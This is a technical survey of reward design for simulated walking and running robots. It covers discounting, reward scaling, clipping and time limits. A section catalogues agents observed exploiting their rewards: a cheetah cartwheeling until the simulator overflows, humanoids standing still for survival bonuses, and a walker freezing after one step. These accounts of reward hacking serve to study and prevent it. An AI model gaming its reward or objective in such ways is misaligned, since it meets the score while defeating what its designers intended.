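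| PyBullet Ant | getting closer to a target 1 km away | yes |
| Minitaur in *Sim-to-Real* | displacement in the desired direction | yes |
| Isaac Gym Ant and Humanoid | getting closer to a target 1 km away, divided by dt | yes, except for the step on which the robot falls |
| Isaac Gym Trifinger | change in the fingertips' distance from the object | yes, while the term is active |
| Isaac Gym ANYmal, Isaac Lab H1 | matching a commanded velocity | no |
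| OmniGibson's potential reward | reduction in a potential chosen by the designer | yes |
| PyTorchRL's HalfCheetah substitute | forward speed before the action | only approximately |
| Control Suite humanoid | running speed multiplied by posture and control factors | no |
| ManiSkill humanoid | horizontal speed in any direction, up to a target | no |
| MotrixLab humanoid, walking | reaching a target speed in a set direction | no |

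## What do discounting, clipping and time limits do to the sum?

With discounting, progress differences no longer cancel exactly. They leave a small reward for the current state, so early progress is worth more than late progress. Reward clipping can shrink a large loss without changing the small gains before it. When a time limit stops the episode, the agent keeps the progress it has made. A learner that treats the limit as a real ending underestimates future reward.

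The environments in the previous sections give the reward Φ(s') − Φ(s), without γ, but most learners discount. For example, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for every algorithm they compared on Walker2d, Hopper and Humanoid in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020).

### A small reward for the state

Adding and subtracting γΦ(s') splits the plain difference into two parts:

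Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s').

The part in brackets is the potential-based shaping of the 1999 theorem, which cannot change the best policy in a process that never ends. The other part rewards the agent on every step with a fraction of the potential of the state it enters. At γ = 0.99, that fraction is 1 per cent.

In an endless process with a bounded potential, the discounted sum of the differences is

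(1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …] − Φ(s₀).

The weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ², … add up to 1, so the first term is a weighted average of the potentials of all later states, in which the nearest states count most. Without discounting, only the last of these potentials would matter.

The table shows how this affects a loop. The agent starts at Φ = 0 and can reach Φ = 10 in one step, and the discount factor is γ = 0.99.

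| Behaviour | Discounted return |
|---|---|
| Stays at 0 | 0 |
| Moves between 10 and 0 forever | 10 − 9.9 + 9.801 − … = 10 / 1.99 ≈ 5.0 |
| Moves to 10 and stays there | 10 |
| Waits 100 steps, then moves to 10 and stays there | 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 |

Looping earns some reward because each gain comes one step before the matching loss. It cannot earn more than staying at the highest point of the loop, because an average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. But it earns more than staying at the bottom or reaching the top 69 or more steps late.

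A running robot gains very little discounted reward from moving back and forth. A HalfCheetah that rocks 0.1 metres forward and back forever receives alternating rewards of +2 and −2, for a discounted total of about 1. If it instead moves steadily forward at 0.1 metres per second, its discounted total is 10.

The split also depends on the potential's zero point. Adding a constant C to Φ does not change the plain difference, because C cancels within each step. But it raises the state reward by (1 − γ)C and lowers the part in brackets by the same amount. The constant therefore matters when a designer replaces the environment's reward with the exact form γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Under that form, a LunarLander craft hovering at Φ = −141 would earn 1.41 points per step. If the designer added 141 to the potential everywhere, the craft would earn nothing. A later section describes recent work on choosing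 this constant.

### Landing, or hovering a little longer

Under LunarLander's actual reward, a craft hovering at its starting height gets no shaping reward. At γ = 0.99, the identity splits this zero into +1.41 from the potential-based part and −1.41 from the state part. For a craft resting on the pad at Φ = +20, the two parts are −0.20 and +0.20. The state part is therefore 1.61 points higher for each step on the pad than for each step at the top. If the craft could move from the top to the pad instantly, it would get 161 points of shaping reward, and waiting 100 steps first would lose about 102 of them to discounting.

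Discounting also shrinks the final +100, to about 37 points when it is 100 steps away and about 13 when it is 200 steps away.

Discounting also makes hovering more attractive, because it reduces the fuel penalties that lie far ahead. Take a craft hovering just above the pad at Φ = −10 with 900 steps left. A good landing gains 30 points of potential and the +100. Hitting the pad at a scaled speed of 0.5 loses 40 points of potential and another 100. Ignoring the short time that either takes, the options compare as follows:

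| | No discounting | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel penalty for hovering to the end | −155 | −102 | −17 |
| Good landing | +130 | +130 | +130 |
| Hard landing | −140 | −140 | −140 |
| Chance of success needed to make an attempt worthwhile | none | 14% | 46% |

Without discounting, even a landing attempt that is sure to crash scores slightly better than hovering until the time limit. At γ = 0.99, the agent should attempt a landing only if its chance of success is nearly 50% or higher. Some users choose a higher γ for this task, such as 0.999 in one set of LunarLander settings on Hugging Face, a site for sharing trained models.

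### Speed and the price of a fall

In BipedalWalker without discounting, a robot that finishes at step 1600 with quarter torque and one that finishes at step 800 with half torque both score 319 points. Discounting favors the faster robot. If each robot walks at a constant speed, the faster one scores 220 points and the slower one 159 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.99, the faster one scores 40 and the slower one 20.

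This preference is strong enough to justify a risky gait. Suppose the slow walk never ends in a fall, while the fast walk has the same small chance of one on every step. At γ = 0.99, the fast walk still has the higher expected discounted return if the robot falls less than once every 600 steps on average. At one fall per 600 steps, the two gaits have equal expected discounted returns, even though almost three quarters of the fast walks would end in a fall before the finish. The fast walk's average undiscounted score would be about 100, compared with 319 for every slow walk.

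Discounting also reduces the value of survival bonuses. In Walker2d, standing still for 1000 steps earns 1000 points undiscounted, but at γ = 0.99 even standing forever is worth only 100. In the earlier model of a robot diving forwards like a rigid stick, the fall earns 120 points for distance. The robot still collects survival bonuses as it falls, and when the episode ends it loses future bonuses worth 100. Diving is therefore better than standing still, whereas without discounting it is worse. In Humanoid, the bonus of 5 points per step is worth 500 if the robot stands forever, while a metre of forward movement earns only 83, so standing still remains better than diving.

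### The swimmer that stopped swimming

Swimmer is the best-documented case of discounting changing what agents learn. In *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer*, Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues (2022) investigated why deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks from the reward on each step, barely reached 100 points, while direct policy search, which tries out whole policies and compares their total scores, easily passed 300. The best published score they found was 362. At 25 points per metre, that is about 14.5 metres, compared with 4 metres for a score of 100.

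One study compared the swimmer's speed over 1000 steps under three control strategies. One was a steady, snake-like swim. The other two were faster at the very beginning and then slowed sharply. In one of those two, the swimmer bent into a U shape and stopped because it could not push itself forward from that position.

Franceschetti and colleagues then added up the speeds with discounting. Throwing the tail forward and staying stuck scored higher than swimming like a snake at γ = 0.99, but the order reversed at γ = 0.99999. They point out that at γ = 0.99, a reward 1000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its full value.

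Suppose an initial lunge earns 2 points on each of 20 steps and nothing afterwards, while a steady swim earns 0.35 points on each of 1000 steps. Without discounting, the lunge totals 40 and the swim 350. With γ = 0.99, the lunge is worth 36.4 and the swim 35.0. With γ = 0.9999, the lunge is worth 40 and the swim 333.

To test the explanation, Franceschetti and colleagues trained four standard algorithms (TRPO, TD3, SAC and TQC) with γ = 0.9999. All four scored above 300, though two were unstable. The TRPO and TD3 models they published on Hugging Face have reported mean scores of 365.5 (*TRPO Agent playing Swimmer-v3*) and 359.1 (*TD3 Agent playing Swimmer-v3*).

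The comparison shows that a stuck swimmer can score higher than a moving one under discounting. It covers only three strategies, so it does not establish their conclusion that the algorithms had been finding the best behaviour for the discounted objective. A swimmer that lunged first and then swam like a snake, if its body allowed it, would do better at γ = 0.99 than one that did only one of these.

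*Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020) had given the same diagnosis two years earlier. It trained a network on 2000 policies, each run 500 times, to predict a policy's undiscounted score, and then used the network's predictions to improve five new policies. All five finished with higher scores than the standard algorithms DDPG, SAC and TD3. This result is consistent with the diagnosis but doesn't show that discounting caused the difference, because the method also differed from these algorithms in other ways.

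A γ of 0.9999 may not be best for every algorithm. RL Baselines3 Zoo, the collection of tuned settings behind the 2022 experiments, lowered γ for SAC and TQC on Swimmer-v4 in November 2024 "for more consistent results". With γ so close to 1, the learner has to estimate sums over about 10,000 steps, ten times the length of an episode, which may explain some of the instability.

Another remedy is to measure Swimmer's speed at a different point, without changing γ. Franceschetti and colleagues say that Swimmer measures speed at the neck, the joint behind the head, and that an earlier paper moved the measurement to the head. Throwing the tail forward then has little effect on the measured speed, so the false solution disappears. Gymnasium's documentation for version 5 calls the tracked point the front tip, which doesn't match their description.

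### Rewards that change on the way to the learner

Many training programs alter the reward before the learner receives it. The usual method for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, rescales rewards to a similar size across tasks. Engstrom and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. Keep a running discounted sum of rewards, R ← γR + r.
2. Track the standard deviation of R over all the steps so far.
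3. Divide each reward by that standard deviation.

PPO's standard code then clips the result, usually to between −5 and 5 or −10 and 10. Stable Baselines3, a popular library of learning algorithms, has a default limit of ±10 (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize*). *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) describes the same scaling and limit, so the practice is still current.

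Gains and losses cancel only if they are divided by the same number, and this divisor changes during training. If the agent gains 10 points while the divisor is 5 and loses them after it has risen to 8, the learner receives +2 and then −1.25, a net reward of 0.75 for the loop. These errors are largest early in training, when the divisor is computed from little data. After a million steps, another 1000-step episode adds only 0.1% to that data.

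Subtracting the average reward would do more harm. If an agent gained 0.2 points on an average step, standing still would earn −0.2 per step instead of 0, which would give the agent a reason to end the episode. Neither Stable Baselines3 nor Gymnasium subtracts the average. According to the documentation of lagom, another training library, doing so would change the shape of the reward and might lower performance.

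Clipping breaks the cancellation when a loss is much larger than the gains before it. Take an agent that gains 2 points on each of 50 steps and then loses all 100 in one step, which returns it to its starting state. With a divisor of 5 and a limit of 10, the learner receives:

| | Original reward | After scaling | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 small gains | +100 | 50 × 0.4 = +20 | +20 |
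| One large loss | −100 | −20 | −10 |
| Whole loop | 0 | 0 | +10 |

The agent now gains reward from every trip round the loop, as the bicycle did when it lost nothing for riding away from the goal. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reports that the standard code for Atari video games replaces every reward with +1, 0 or −1 according to its sign, which is an even cruder method. The loop's 50 positive rewards and one negative reward would then add up to 50 − 1 = 49 points.

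In BipedalWalker, a clipping limit of 10 doesn't affect the rewards for ordinary steps, but it can reduce the −100 penalty for a fall. If a robot earns 0.2 points per step and falls once every 500 steps, the divisor in Stable Baselines3's code settles at about 6.5 with γ = 0.99. The code then clips any loss beyond 65 points, so a fall counts as −65 instead of −100. If the robot improves and falls only once every 1600 steps, the divisor settles at about 4.1 and a fall counts as −41. The penalty therefore shrinks as the robot gets better at walking, although in practice the falls from early training stay in the statistics and keep the divisor higher for a while.

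Gymnasium's version does not clip, but it treats the final step of an episode differently. It clears the earlier rewards from the running sum and carries that step's reward into the next episode, so the −100 from one fall affects the statistics for many steps afterwards. For the robot that falls every 500 steps, the divisor would be about 30 instead of 6.5. Two users who both normalise the same rewards could therefore train on values that differ by a factor of more than four.

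The evidence for reward scaling is stronger than the evidence for clipping. Engstrom and colleagues trained agents on Humanoid and Walker2d with every combination of four changes to basic PPO, and reward scaling was among the changes needed for the highest scores. They did not have the computing power to test clipping in the same way. An ICLR Blog Track post finds no clear evidence that clipping helps once rewards are scaled. A user who suspects that clipping hides the penalty for a fall can therefore raise the limit without giving up a proven benefit.

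Scaling can also make published scores hard to interpret. According to Stable Baselines3's LunarLander example, evaluation scores will include any changes to the reward unless the user records the original rewards first. Thresholds set on the original scale, such as 200 for LunarLander, don't apply to the altered scores.

### When time runs out

If a time limit stops an episode in the middle of a movement, the undiscounted return still includes all the progress the agent has made, even progress it was about to lose. A runner therefore benefits from a final dive, because the dive adds distance before the limit and the episode ends before the fall can reduce the return.

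In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) saw this happen on Hopper with a 300-step limit. When they added the remaining time to the agent's observations, it learned to jump forward just before the end, which they call a "photo finish". An agent without that observation did not learn the jump because it could not tell when the episode was about to end.

The jump is correct if the aim is to get as far as possible in 300 steps. But if the aim is to keep hopping, the time limit is only there to make training convenient, and the learner should not treat it as the end of the task.

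The distinction matters because most learners estimate the value of a state, which is the discounted reward they expect from it onwards. After a step with reward r that leads to state s', a simple learner moves its estimate for the previous state towards

- r, if the episode has really ended
- r + γV(s') otherwise, where V(s') is its current estimate for the new state.

Using V(s') in this way is called bootstrapping. Pardo and colleagues argue that the learner should also bootstrap when a time limit stops an episode that would otherwise have continued.

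If a BipedalWalker robot could walk forever and earn 0.2 points per step, the value of its state at γ = 0.99 would be 0.2 / 0.01 = 20. A learner that treats the time limit as a real ending moves its estimate towards 0.2 on the last step and about 20 on the others, although the robot's observations may be the same. If 1 step in 300 reaches the time limit, the estimate settles at about 15. With a limit of 1600 steps, it settles at about 18.8, so the error is smaller for longer episodes.

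With γ = 1, the conflict becomes much worse. The learner may have to give the same value to a robot with 1600 steps left, which can still earn 320 points, and a robot with one step left, which can earn only 0.2.

Pardo and colleagues tested PPO with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks, with 10 runs per task. At γ = 0.99, the two versions often began equally well, but on tasks such as Walker2d and Humanoid the version without the remaining time later stopped improving. Its agents had become good enough to reach the time limit regularly, which made their value estimates inconsistent. At γ = 1, this version often failed badly. On Hopper, it learned to stand in place and collect the survival bonus.

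Their second experiment tested bootstrapping at the time limit by training PPO on Hopper and Walker2d in 300-step episodes, then letting the agents run for up to a million steps. The agents that bootstrapped at the limit clearly outperformed ordinary PPO, including a version trained with the usual 1000-step limit. Even when trained in episodes of only 200 steps, a hopper learned to keep going for at least a million steps, more than two hours of simulated time.

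A designer who adds potential-based shaping to a task with a time limit should set the final potential to zero at a real ending, as the first section explained, but leave it unchanged at the time limit if the agent bootstraps there. The shaped value of the last state is its ordinary value minus its potential, so bootstrapping adds γ^T × (V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)) to the return. This cancels the γ^T Φ(s_T) left over from the shaping rewards, so they give the agent no reason to be in a state of high potential when time runs out.

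## What exploits have agents been observed to find?

Researchers have seen agents move on their backs, turn cartwheels, stand still for a whole episode to collect survival bonuses, and freeze after one step to avoid the penalty for a fall. Most of these behaviours appear to score lower than the intended gait, which makes them failures to learn rather than exploits. The clearest exception is a HalfCheetah that cartwheels faster than it could otherwise run. No agent in these cases earned progress reward by moving back and forth.

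### Telling an exploit from a failure to learn

An exploit is behaviour that earns high reward under the code as written but isn't what the designers wanted. Odd behaviour can also be a local optimum, where small changes lower the return but a very different behaviour would score higher. An agent stuck there has failed to learn the task, even though the intended behaviour would earn the highest return.

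In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) reserves the term "reward hacking" for solutions that earn more reward than the intended one. He considers these much less common than poor local optima. To distinguish the two, we need the scores of both the odd behaviour and the intended one in the same environment, but many reports give neither.

Earlier sections inferred from the code that some behaviours are possible, such as crossing BipedalWalker's course on the robot's knees. This section covers behaviours that people reported seeing in simulation. The dated reports are from 2018 to 2021, so they describe older versions of the environments and the algorithms of that time.

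### Gaits that no reward term restricts

HalfCheetah's reward depends on distance and motor use, so the robot can earn it in any posture. Irpan describes a cheetah that moved forward on its back after training with Normalized Advantage Function, a learning algorithm for continuous actions. He gives no score or environment version. He guesses that the agent first found, through random actions, that falling forward earned more than standing still. Once it fell forward reliably, it would have found that a single burst of force produced a backflip, which earned a bit more. After the backflip, pushing itself along on its back was probably easier to learn than getting up and running.

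A rough calculation supports his view that this is a local optimum. Suppose the cheetah moves at 3 metres per second on its back and could run at 6, and that getting up takes 40 steps without any progress. Ignoring the penalty for using the motors, staying on its back earns 3000 points in a full episode, and getting up to run earns 5760. Getting up is still better with a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, at 401 points to 300. But these figures assume the cheetah already knows how to run. One that doesn't would lose about 3 points on every step it spent practising.

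Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2019), in *Teach Biped Robots to Walk via Gait Principles and Reinforcement Learning*, also treat unnatural gaits as local optima. They added a reward based on gait principles to Roboschool's Walker2d, and the test reward rose by 23.5 per cent. If unnatural gaits earned more than natural ones, steering the agent towards natural walking should have lowered its score. The comparison is fair only if the test scores exclude the added reward.

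*Learning to Run challenge solutions* (2018) describes similar gaits in a competition to make a simulated human body run. One team's first agents jumped like kangaroos, with both legs moving together. The team suspected the agents were exploring poorly, so it made them hold each action for four simulation steps. This produced a slow but steady walker that scored about 20 points. Other agents walked or ran without bending one leg. The team then added a reward for keeping the knee angle within a set range, which improved the walking style and made training significantly faster.

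In the PyBullet experiments of *Learning to Locomote*, holding each action for longer helped only some robots. Humanoid learned best when the agent held each action for three or four control steps, but Walker2D and Hopper learned best when the agent chose a new action on every step.

Unnatural movement may sometimes earn more reward than natural movement. *Learning to Locomote* discusses an experiment that multiplied the robots' torque limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6. Robots with higher limits earned more reward, and such limits tend to produce unnatural movement. The paper suggests starting with a high limit, so that the agent can discover how to walk, and then gradually lowering it, without changing the reward function.

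### A robot that redesigns its legs

BipedalWalker normally has a fixed body. In *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, Ha (2018) let the learning algorithm change the length and width of each of the four leg parts in BipedalWalker-v2 by up to 75 per cent in either direction. Material densities and motor joint settings stayed the same.

The algorithm treats the leg measurements like the weights of the neural network that controls the robot. It draws 192 combinations of weights and measurements at random, runs each for 16 episodes, and shifts the distribution it draws from towards the combinations with higher average returns. Ha repeated this for 5000 generations.

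With the original body, the robot learned to skip across the terrain and scored 347. With the redesigned body, it bounced forward on longer, thinner legs that it used as springs, and scored 359. Over ten training runs, the original body scored between 343 and 347 and the redesigned one between 352 and 359.

The redesigned robot gained its extra points by losing fewer to motor use and leaning. Covering the whole course earns 364 points whatever the robot's body, so the original lost about 17 points to these two penalties and the redesigned one lost about 5. In Roboschool's Ant task, the points for distance have no such limit, and the same method raised the average score over ten runs from 3139 to 5267.

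The experiment was meant to find better bodies, so bouncing on longer legs isn't an exploit. But Ha warns that the method can produce unrealistic designs if the measurements have no limits. Without the 75 per cent limit, the algorithm usually lengthened the rear legs early in training, which let the robot tumble further along the course. With the measurements scaled differently, it produced an extremely tall robot that fell over and landed at the exit.

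The robot needs legs at least 84 units long to cross the 84-unit course by toppling. The original legs measure about 2.3 units. The fall would earn 364 points for progress and lose at most about 8 for the lean, provided the hull crossed the finish line before it touched the ground. That total of about 356 would beat the skipping gait if the penalty for motor use during the fall were less than 9 points. The tall robot may therefore be a true exploit, but only in a version of the task that lets the agent change its body.

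### Standing still for the survival bonus

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, saw agents stand still for entire episodes in the MuJoCo tasks of Gym 0.9.3. They were testing Augmented Random Search (ARS), a simple algorithm whose policy is a single matrix, M, that converts observations into motor settings. ARS draws a random matrix δ and runs one episode with M + νδ and another with M − νδ, where ν sets the size of the change. After trying several such pairs, it updates the policy:

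M ← M + α / (bσ) × Σ (r₊ − r₋) δ.

Here r₊ and r₋ are the returns of the two episodes in a pair, α is the learning rate, b is the number of pairs used and σ is the standard deviation of their returns. The update moves the policy towards the changes that raised the return.

In Humanoid-v1, standing still for a whole episode earns 5000 points in survival bonuses, minus a small motor penalty. The best gaits that ARS found averaged over 11,500 points, more than twice as much. Mania and colleagues describe the standing policies as likely local optima.

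The bonus can trap ARS in a policy that only stands. Suppose M makes the humanoid stand, and a random change to M makes it step forward and fall after 100 steps. That episode earns 500 points in bonuses, 4500 fewer than standing for the whole episode. Version 5 of the task rewards forward movement at about 83 points per metre, so the humanoid would have to cover 54 metres in 1.5 seconds to make up the loss. The update therefore moves the policy away from stepping, even if the step was a good start to a walk.

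Mania and colleagues responded by subtracting the survival bonus during training. Standing then earns roughly nothing, while lurching forward a metre earns about 83 points, so updates push the policy towards movement. They still evaluated the trained policies with the standard reward, including the bonus.

They also questioned the score thresholds in earlier papers, which had counted Humanoid as learned at 2500 or 5280 points. A humanoid can reach the first by standing for half an episode. If it stays up for the whole episode, it needs only 280 points from movement to reach the second, or about 3.4 metres at the version 5 rate. Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6000 instead.

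Even with the bonus removed, ARS did not always find a normal walk. Some humanoids hopped on one leg, some walked backwards and others moved in a swirling motion. These gaits appeared in the runs that improved more slowly, which suggests they were also local optima, although Mania and colleagues do not list a score for each gait. They trained ARS on each task with 100 random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices), and it succeeded with about 70 per cent of the seeds on most tasks but only 20 per cent on Walker2d-v1.

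Removing the survival bonus can also make the agent's behavior worse. In *Learning to Locomote*'s comparison of bonuses, the Walker2D robot tended to fall forward when trained with no bonus, while with a bonus of 5 it balanced but never stepped forward. The test scores excluded the bonus, so agents trained with a larger one had no automatic advantage.

The difference may lie in how the algorithms explore. Mania and colleagues suspect that Gym's designers included the bonus to help policies that choose their actions partly at random, because the randomness keeps the robot moving. ARS uses deterministic policies and tests each change to them over whole episodes. *Learning to Locomote* used TD3, which adds random noise to its actions during training. A robot that the noise keeps knocking off balance may need an extra reward for staying up. But the two studies also used different simulators,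 so comparing them doesn't isolate this cause.

The way the agent controls the motors can make standing still easier to learn. In the standard tasks, the agent sets each motor's torque. *Learning to Locomote* also tried letting the agent choose target angles for the joints, with a simple controller computing the torque as

τ = −k_p (q − q̄) − k_d q̇,

where q is the joint's angle, q̄ is the target, q̇ is the joint's speed, and k_p and k_d are constants. An agent that outputs the same targets on every step holds a fixed pose and collects the survival bonus. With torque control, it would have to keep adjusting its output to hold the pose.

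This problem was worst in Walker2D. The researchers solved it by starting training episodes from a wide range of joint angles, then returned to the usual starting pose once the agent had learned a basic gait.

Even without an exploit, a gait that scores well from the usual starting pose can fail from most others. With torque control, a Walker2D agent trained from the usual pose scored 2459 from that pose, but only 199 when the starting angles varied over half of each joint's range. An agent trained on that wider range scored 1793. Testing only from the usual pose would not reveal this weakness.

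In *Is this reward function good for competition evaluation?*, the user luckeciano complained of a similar problem in osim-rl, a simulator of a human body moved by muscles. The task was to walk in directions set by a map of target velocities. luckeciano pointed out that the positive reward came from staying alive and from the duration of footsteps, so an agent could take one very long step and stay where it was.

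In a test, an agent that took a single footstep earned 47 points and lost only about 10 to effort and velocity errors. luckeciano concluded that an agent could get almost all of the available reward without leaving the start, and warned that top competition entries might not walk at all. luckeciano had initially believed that the target velocity at the start was zero, so that standing there would incur no velocity penalty, but later withdrew that claim.

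The complaint includes no score for an agent that walked well, so we can't tell whether standing still was the better policy. It's also unclear whether the agent had learned the behaviour in training. But the reward terms described clearly differ from a progress difference, which rewards net displacement and would have given this agent almost nothing.

### Freezing to avoid a fall

BipedalWalker has no survival bonus, but the −100 penalty for falling can also discourage an agent from walking. Dibachi and Azoulay (2021) trained agents on BipedalWalker-v3 for a Stanford course project, *Teaching a Robot to Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*. In many of their deep Q-learning runs, the robot took one step forward and then stood still until the episode ended.

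Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate the value of each possible action, so it needs a limited list of actions. Dibachi and Azoulay allowed each of the four motors only three settings: −1, 0 and 1. This gave the agent 81 combinations, but no way to run a motor gently. After 10,000 episodes, most scores were still close to zero, far below the 300 needed to solve the task.

An agent that can take only a few steps before falling scores higher by standing still, so it has an incentive to stop walking.

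The freezing also depended on the learning rate. Dibachi and Azoulay also trained the robot with ARS, and at a rate of 0.001 its average score was still only slightly above zero after 1500 episodes, which they interpreted as one step followed by standing still. At 0.02, the robot learned to take several steps. At 0.06, it passed 300 points in fewer than 400 episodes, so a much better policy than freezing was available under the same reward. They ran only two or three experiments at each rate, but the gap between a score near zero and one above 300 is large.

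Hovering in LunarLander looks like a similar failure. The familiar accounts of it are informal descriptions of training runs, which are weaker evidence than scores reported for a specific environment version and algorithm. By the earlier estimates, an agent that hovers scores far less than one that lands well.

*Learning to Run challenge solutions* reports that adding a penalty for falling produced an "ultra-cautious agent" that always lasted the whole episode but moved much more slowly on average. Unlike the frozen BipedalWalker, this agent kept moving. Whether its caution was an exploit depends on the size of the penalty. A large enough penalty would make slow, safe movement the best policy under the altered reward, even though the aim of the competition was to run.

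Leaving out a penalty can cause the opposite problem. Irpan heard from a colleague about an agent that had to navigate a room. Leaving the room ended the episode without a penalty, and the agent was receiving mostly negative rewards inside, so it learned to leave quickly. The logic is sound, because if each further step loses reward on average, the agent gets a higher total reward by ending the episode early.

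### Cartwheels that broke the simulator

The strongest example of an exploit comes from HalfCheetah-v3. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PETS, an algorithm that learns to predict how the robot will move and uses the predictions to plan. It works in a repeating cycle:

1. Train a group of neural networks on all the movements recorded so far.
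2. Try out many sequences of actions in the networks' predictions and look for those with the highest total reward.
3. Act on the plan in the real simulator and record what happens.

Zhang and colleagues used automatic search to choose the many PETS settings that a person normally chooses, such as how far ahead to plan and how fast the networks learn. One of their search methods, population-based training, trains a group of agents together. At regular intervals it replaces the worst agents with copies of the best and makes small random changes to the copied settings. The searches scored agents by their average return over the last three trials.

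*The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a tuned cheetah agent that learned to turn a stumble into a cartwheel. By cartwheeling repeatedly, it reached much higher speeds than it otherwise could, and eventually moved so fast that MuJoCo's calculations became unstable. The paper's sample warning message shows a time of 40.42 seconds, or about step 808 of a 1000-step episode.

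Zhang and colleagues plot HalfCheetah scores on a scale that extends to 50,000. At 20 points per metre, a score of 50,000 would require the cheetah to travel 2.5 kilometres in 50 seconds, an average of 50 metres per second. They also mark where their evaluations began to hit numerical overflow, meaning that values became too large for the simulator to handle.

The cartwheels fit the definition of an exploit because the designers wanted the cheetah to run, and cartwheeling was faster. The forward reward correctly measured how far the cheetah had moved in the simulation, but the reward had no term for posture, and version 5 still has none.

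The overflow could also produce reward. If a numerical error moved the cheetah's recorded position forward by a kilometre, the difference reward would add 20,000 points. However, neither account shows that the agents gained points from the overflow itself, and both describe it as a consequence of the extreme speed.

The search for better settings probably made the exploit easier to find. The agent was trained to maximize reward, and the search kept the settings that produced the highest returns. It would therefore have kept settings that made cartwheels possible, even if nobody wanted that behavior. The same may happen whenever researchers tune an algorithm on the score alone.

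### How many cases attack the difference term?

The table groups the cases by the part of the reward that allowed or encouraged them. "Lower" means the observed behaviour scores lower than the intended behaviour under the training reward, which would make the case a failure to learn.

| Observed behaviour | Environment and algorithm | What allowed or encouraged it | Score compared with the intended behaviour |
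|---|---|---|---|
| Moves on its back | HalfCheetah, Normalized Advantage Function | no term for posture | probably lower |
| Hops on one leg, walks backwards or swirls | Humanoid-v1, ARS | no term for gait | probably lower |
| Walks unnaturally | Roboschool Walker2d | no term for gait | probably lower |
| Jumps like a kangaroo | Learning to Run | no term for gait | probably lower |
| Topples onto the finish line | BipedalWalker-v2 with unlimited leg sizes, population search | no limit on the body | possibly higher |
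| Cartwheels | HalfCheetah-v3, PETS | no term for posture | higher |
| Stands still | Humanoid-v1, ARS | survival bonus | lower |
| Balances without stepping | PyBullet Walker2D with a bonus of 5, TD3 | survival bonus | probably lower |
| Falls forward | PyBullet Walker2D with no bonus, TD3 | missing survival bonus | probably lower |
| Takes one long footstep | osim-rl | survival and footstep bonuses | unknown |
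| Takes one step and freezes | BipedalWalker-v3, deep Q-learning and ARS | penalty for falling | lower |
| Moves very cautiously | Learning to Run with an added penalty | penalty for falling | unknown |

The previous section described three more cases: the hopper that jumps just before the time limit, the hopper that stands in place when γ = 1, and the swimmer that throws its tail forward and gets stuck. These bring the total to 15, excluding informal accounts of hovering in LunarLander. No agent in these 15 cases exploited the difference term itself, which would mean collecting progress reward without making net progress.

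The hopper's final jump, the swimmer's lunge and the walker's forward fall come closest to exploiting the progress reward. Each earns reward in a short burst that the robot could not sustain. But the robot does cover the ground it is rewarded for, so the problem lies in the time limit, the discounting or the agent's failure to learn a lasting gait.

This count covers only reported behaviours, and people are more likely to report a behaviour that looks funny or ruins an experiment than one that gains a few points unnoticed. For example, a robot that rocked back and forth to earn a little discounted reward might be mistaken for one that had not learned to walk.

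Agents have gone in circles to collect reward when the reward counted gains but not losses. The simulated bicycle, whose reward was not a signed difference, did this. Irpan describes a similar case in a boat-racing game, also without a signed-difference reward, where the agent was supposed to finish the race but could score more by collecting power-ups repeatedly.

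## Do strictly potential-based rewards train better walkers?

Experiments on simulated walkers have not shown that the strict potential-based form, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), trains better than a plain difference. One team tried both on a humanoid robot and found the plain difference more stable, although potentials made the robot's reward easier to tune. In another study, a potential built from video of a human runner doubled the agent's speed after 12 hours of training. Penalties for motor use should stay outside the potential, because designers want them to change the optimal policy.

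### The same hints in two forms

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated MIT Humanoid to run at commanded speeds in Isaac Gym. They fixed the robot's arms, which left ten leg joints to control. The agent chose a target angle for each joint 100 times per second.

The baseline reward gave up to 10 points per step for matching the commanded velocity and up to 5 for matching the commanded turning rate. It subtracted small amounts for torque and abrupt changes of target, and larger amounts for straining the joints. The robot lost 100 points if an episode ended early, for example because it tilted too far.

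They added three hints about posture to this: keep the body upright, keep it 0.6 metres high, and keep the legs symmetrical and untwisted. Each hint is a number that is highest when the posture is right. The agent received that number on every step in the direct version, and the change in the number in the potential version.

Jeon and colleagues trained ten agents with each version and ten with the baseline reward alone. Each run used 4096 simulated robots in parallel and 1000 rounds of PPO. They scored all the agents on the baseline reward only, so the hints could not inflate a score.

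| | Baseline only | Direct hints | Hints as potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final baseline reward | in between | slightly lower | slightly higher |
| Variance between runs | 2.025 | 1.905 | 0.946 |
| Gait | legs turned inward, frequent failures in fast turns | legs straight | legs straight |
| Average body height | not given | 0.596 m | 0.639 m |

The agents trained with potential-based rewards also learned faster, but Jeon and colleagues call the gain marginal. They describe the lower variance as significant, although with ten runs per group a twofold difference could easily arise by chance.

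Jeon and colleagues saw the larger effect when they changed the weights. They added one hint at a time to the baseline and trained agents with that hint's weight set between a tenth and ten times the tuned value. With direct hints, a high weight made the agents perfect their posture at the expense of the task. The upright hint hurt performance most, since a running body naturally sways and leans into turns. With potentials, performance changed much less. The researchers conclude that the main benefit of potentials is easier tuning.

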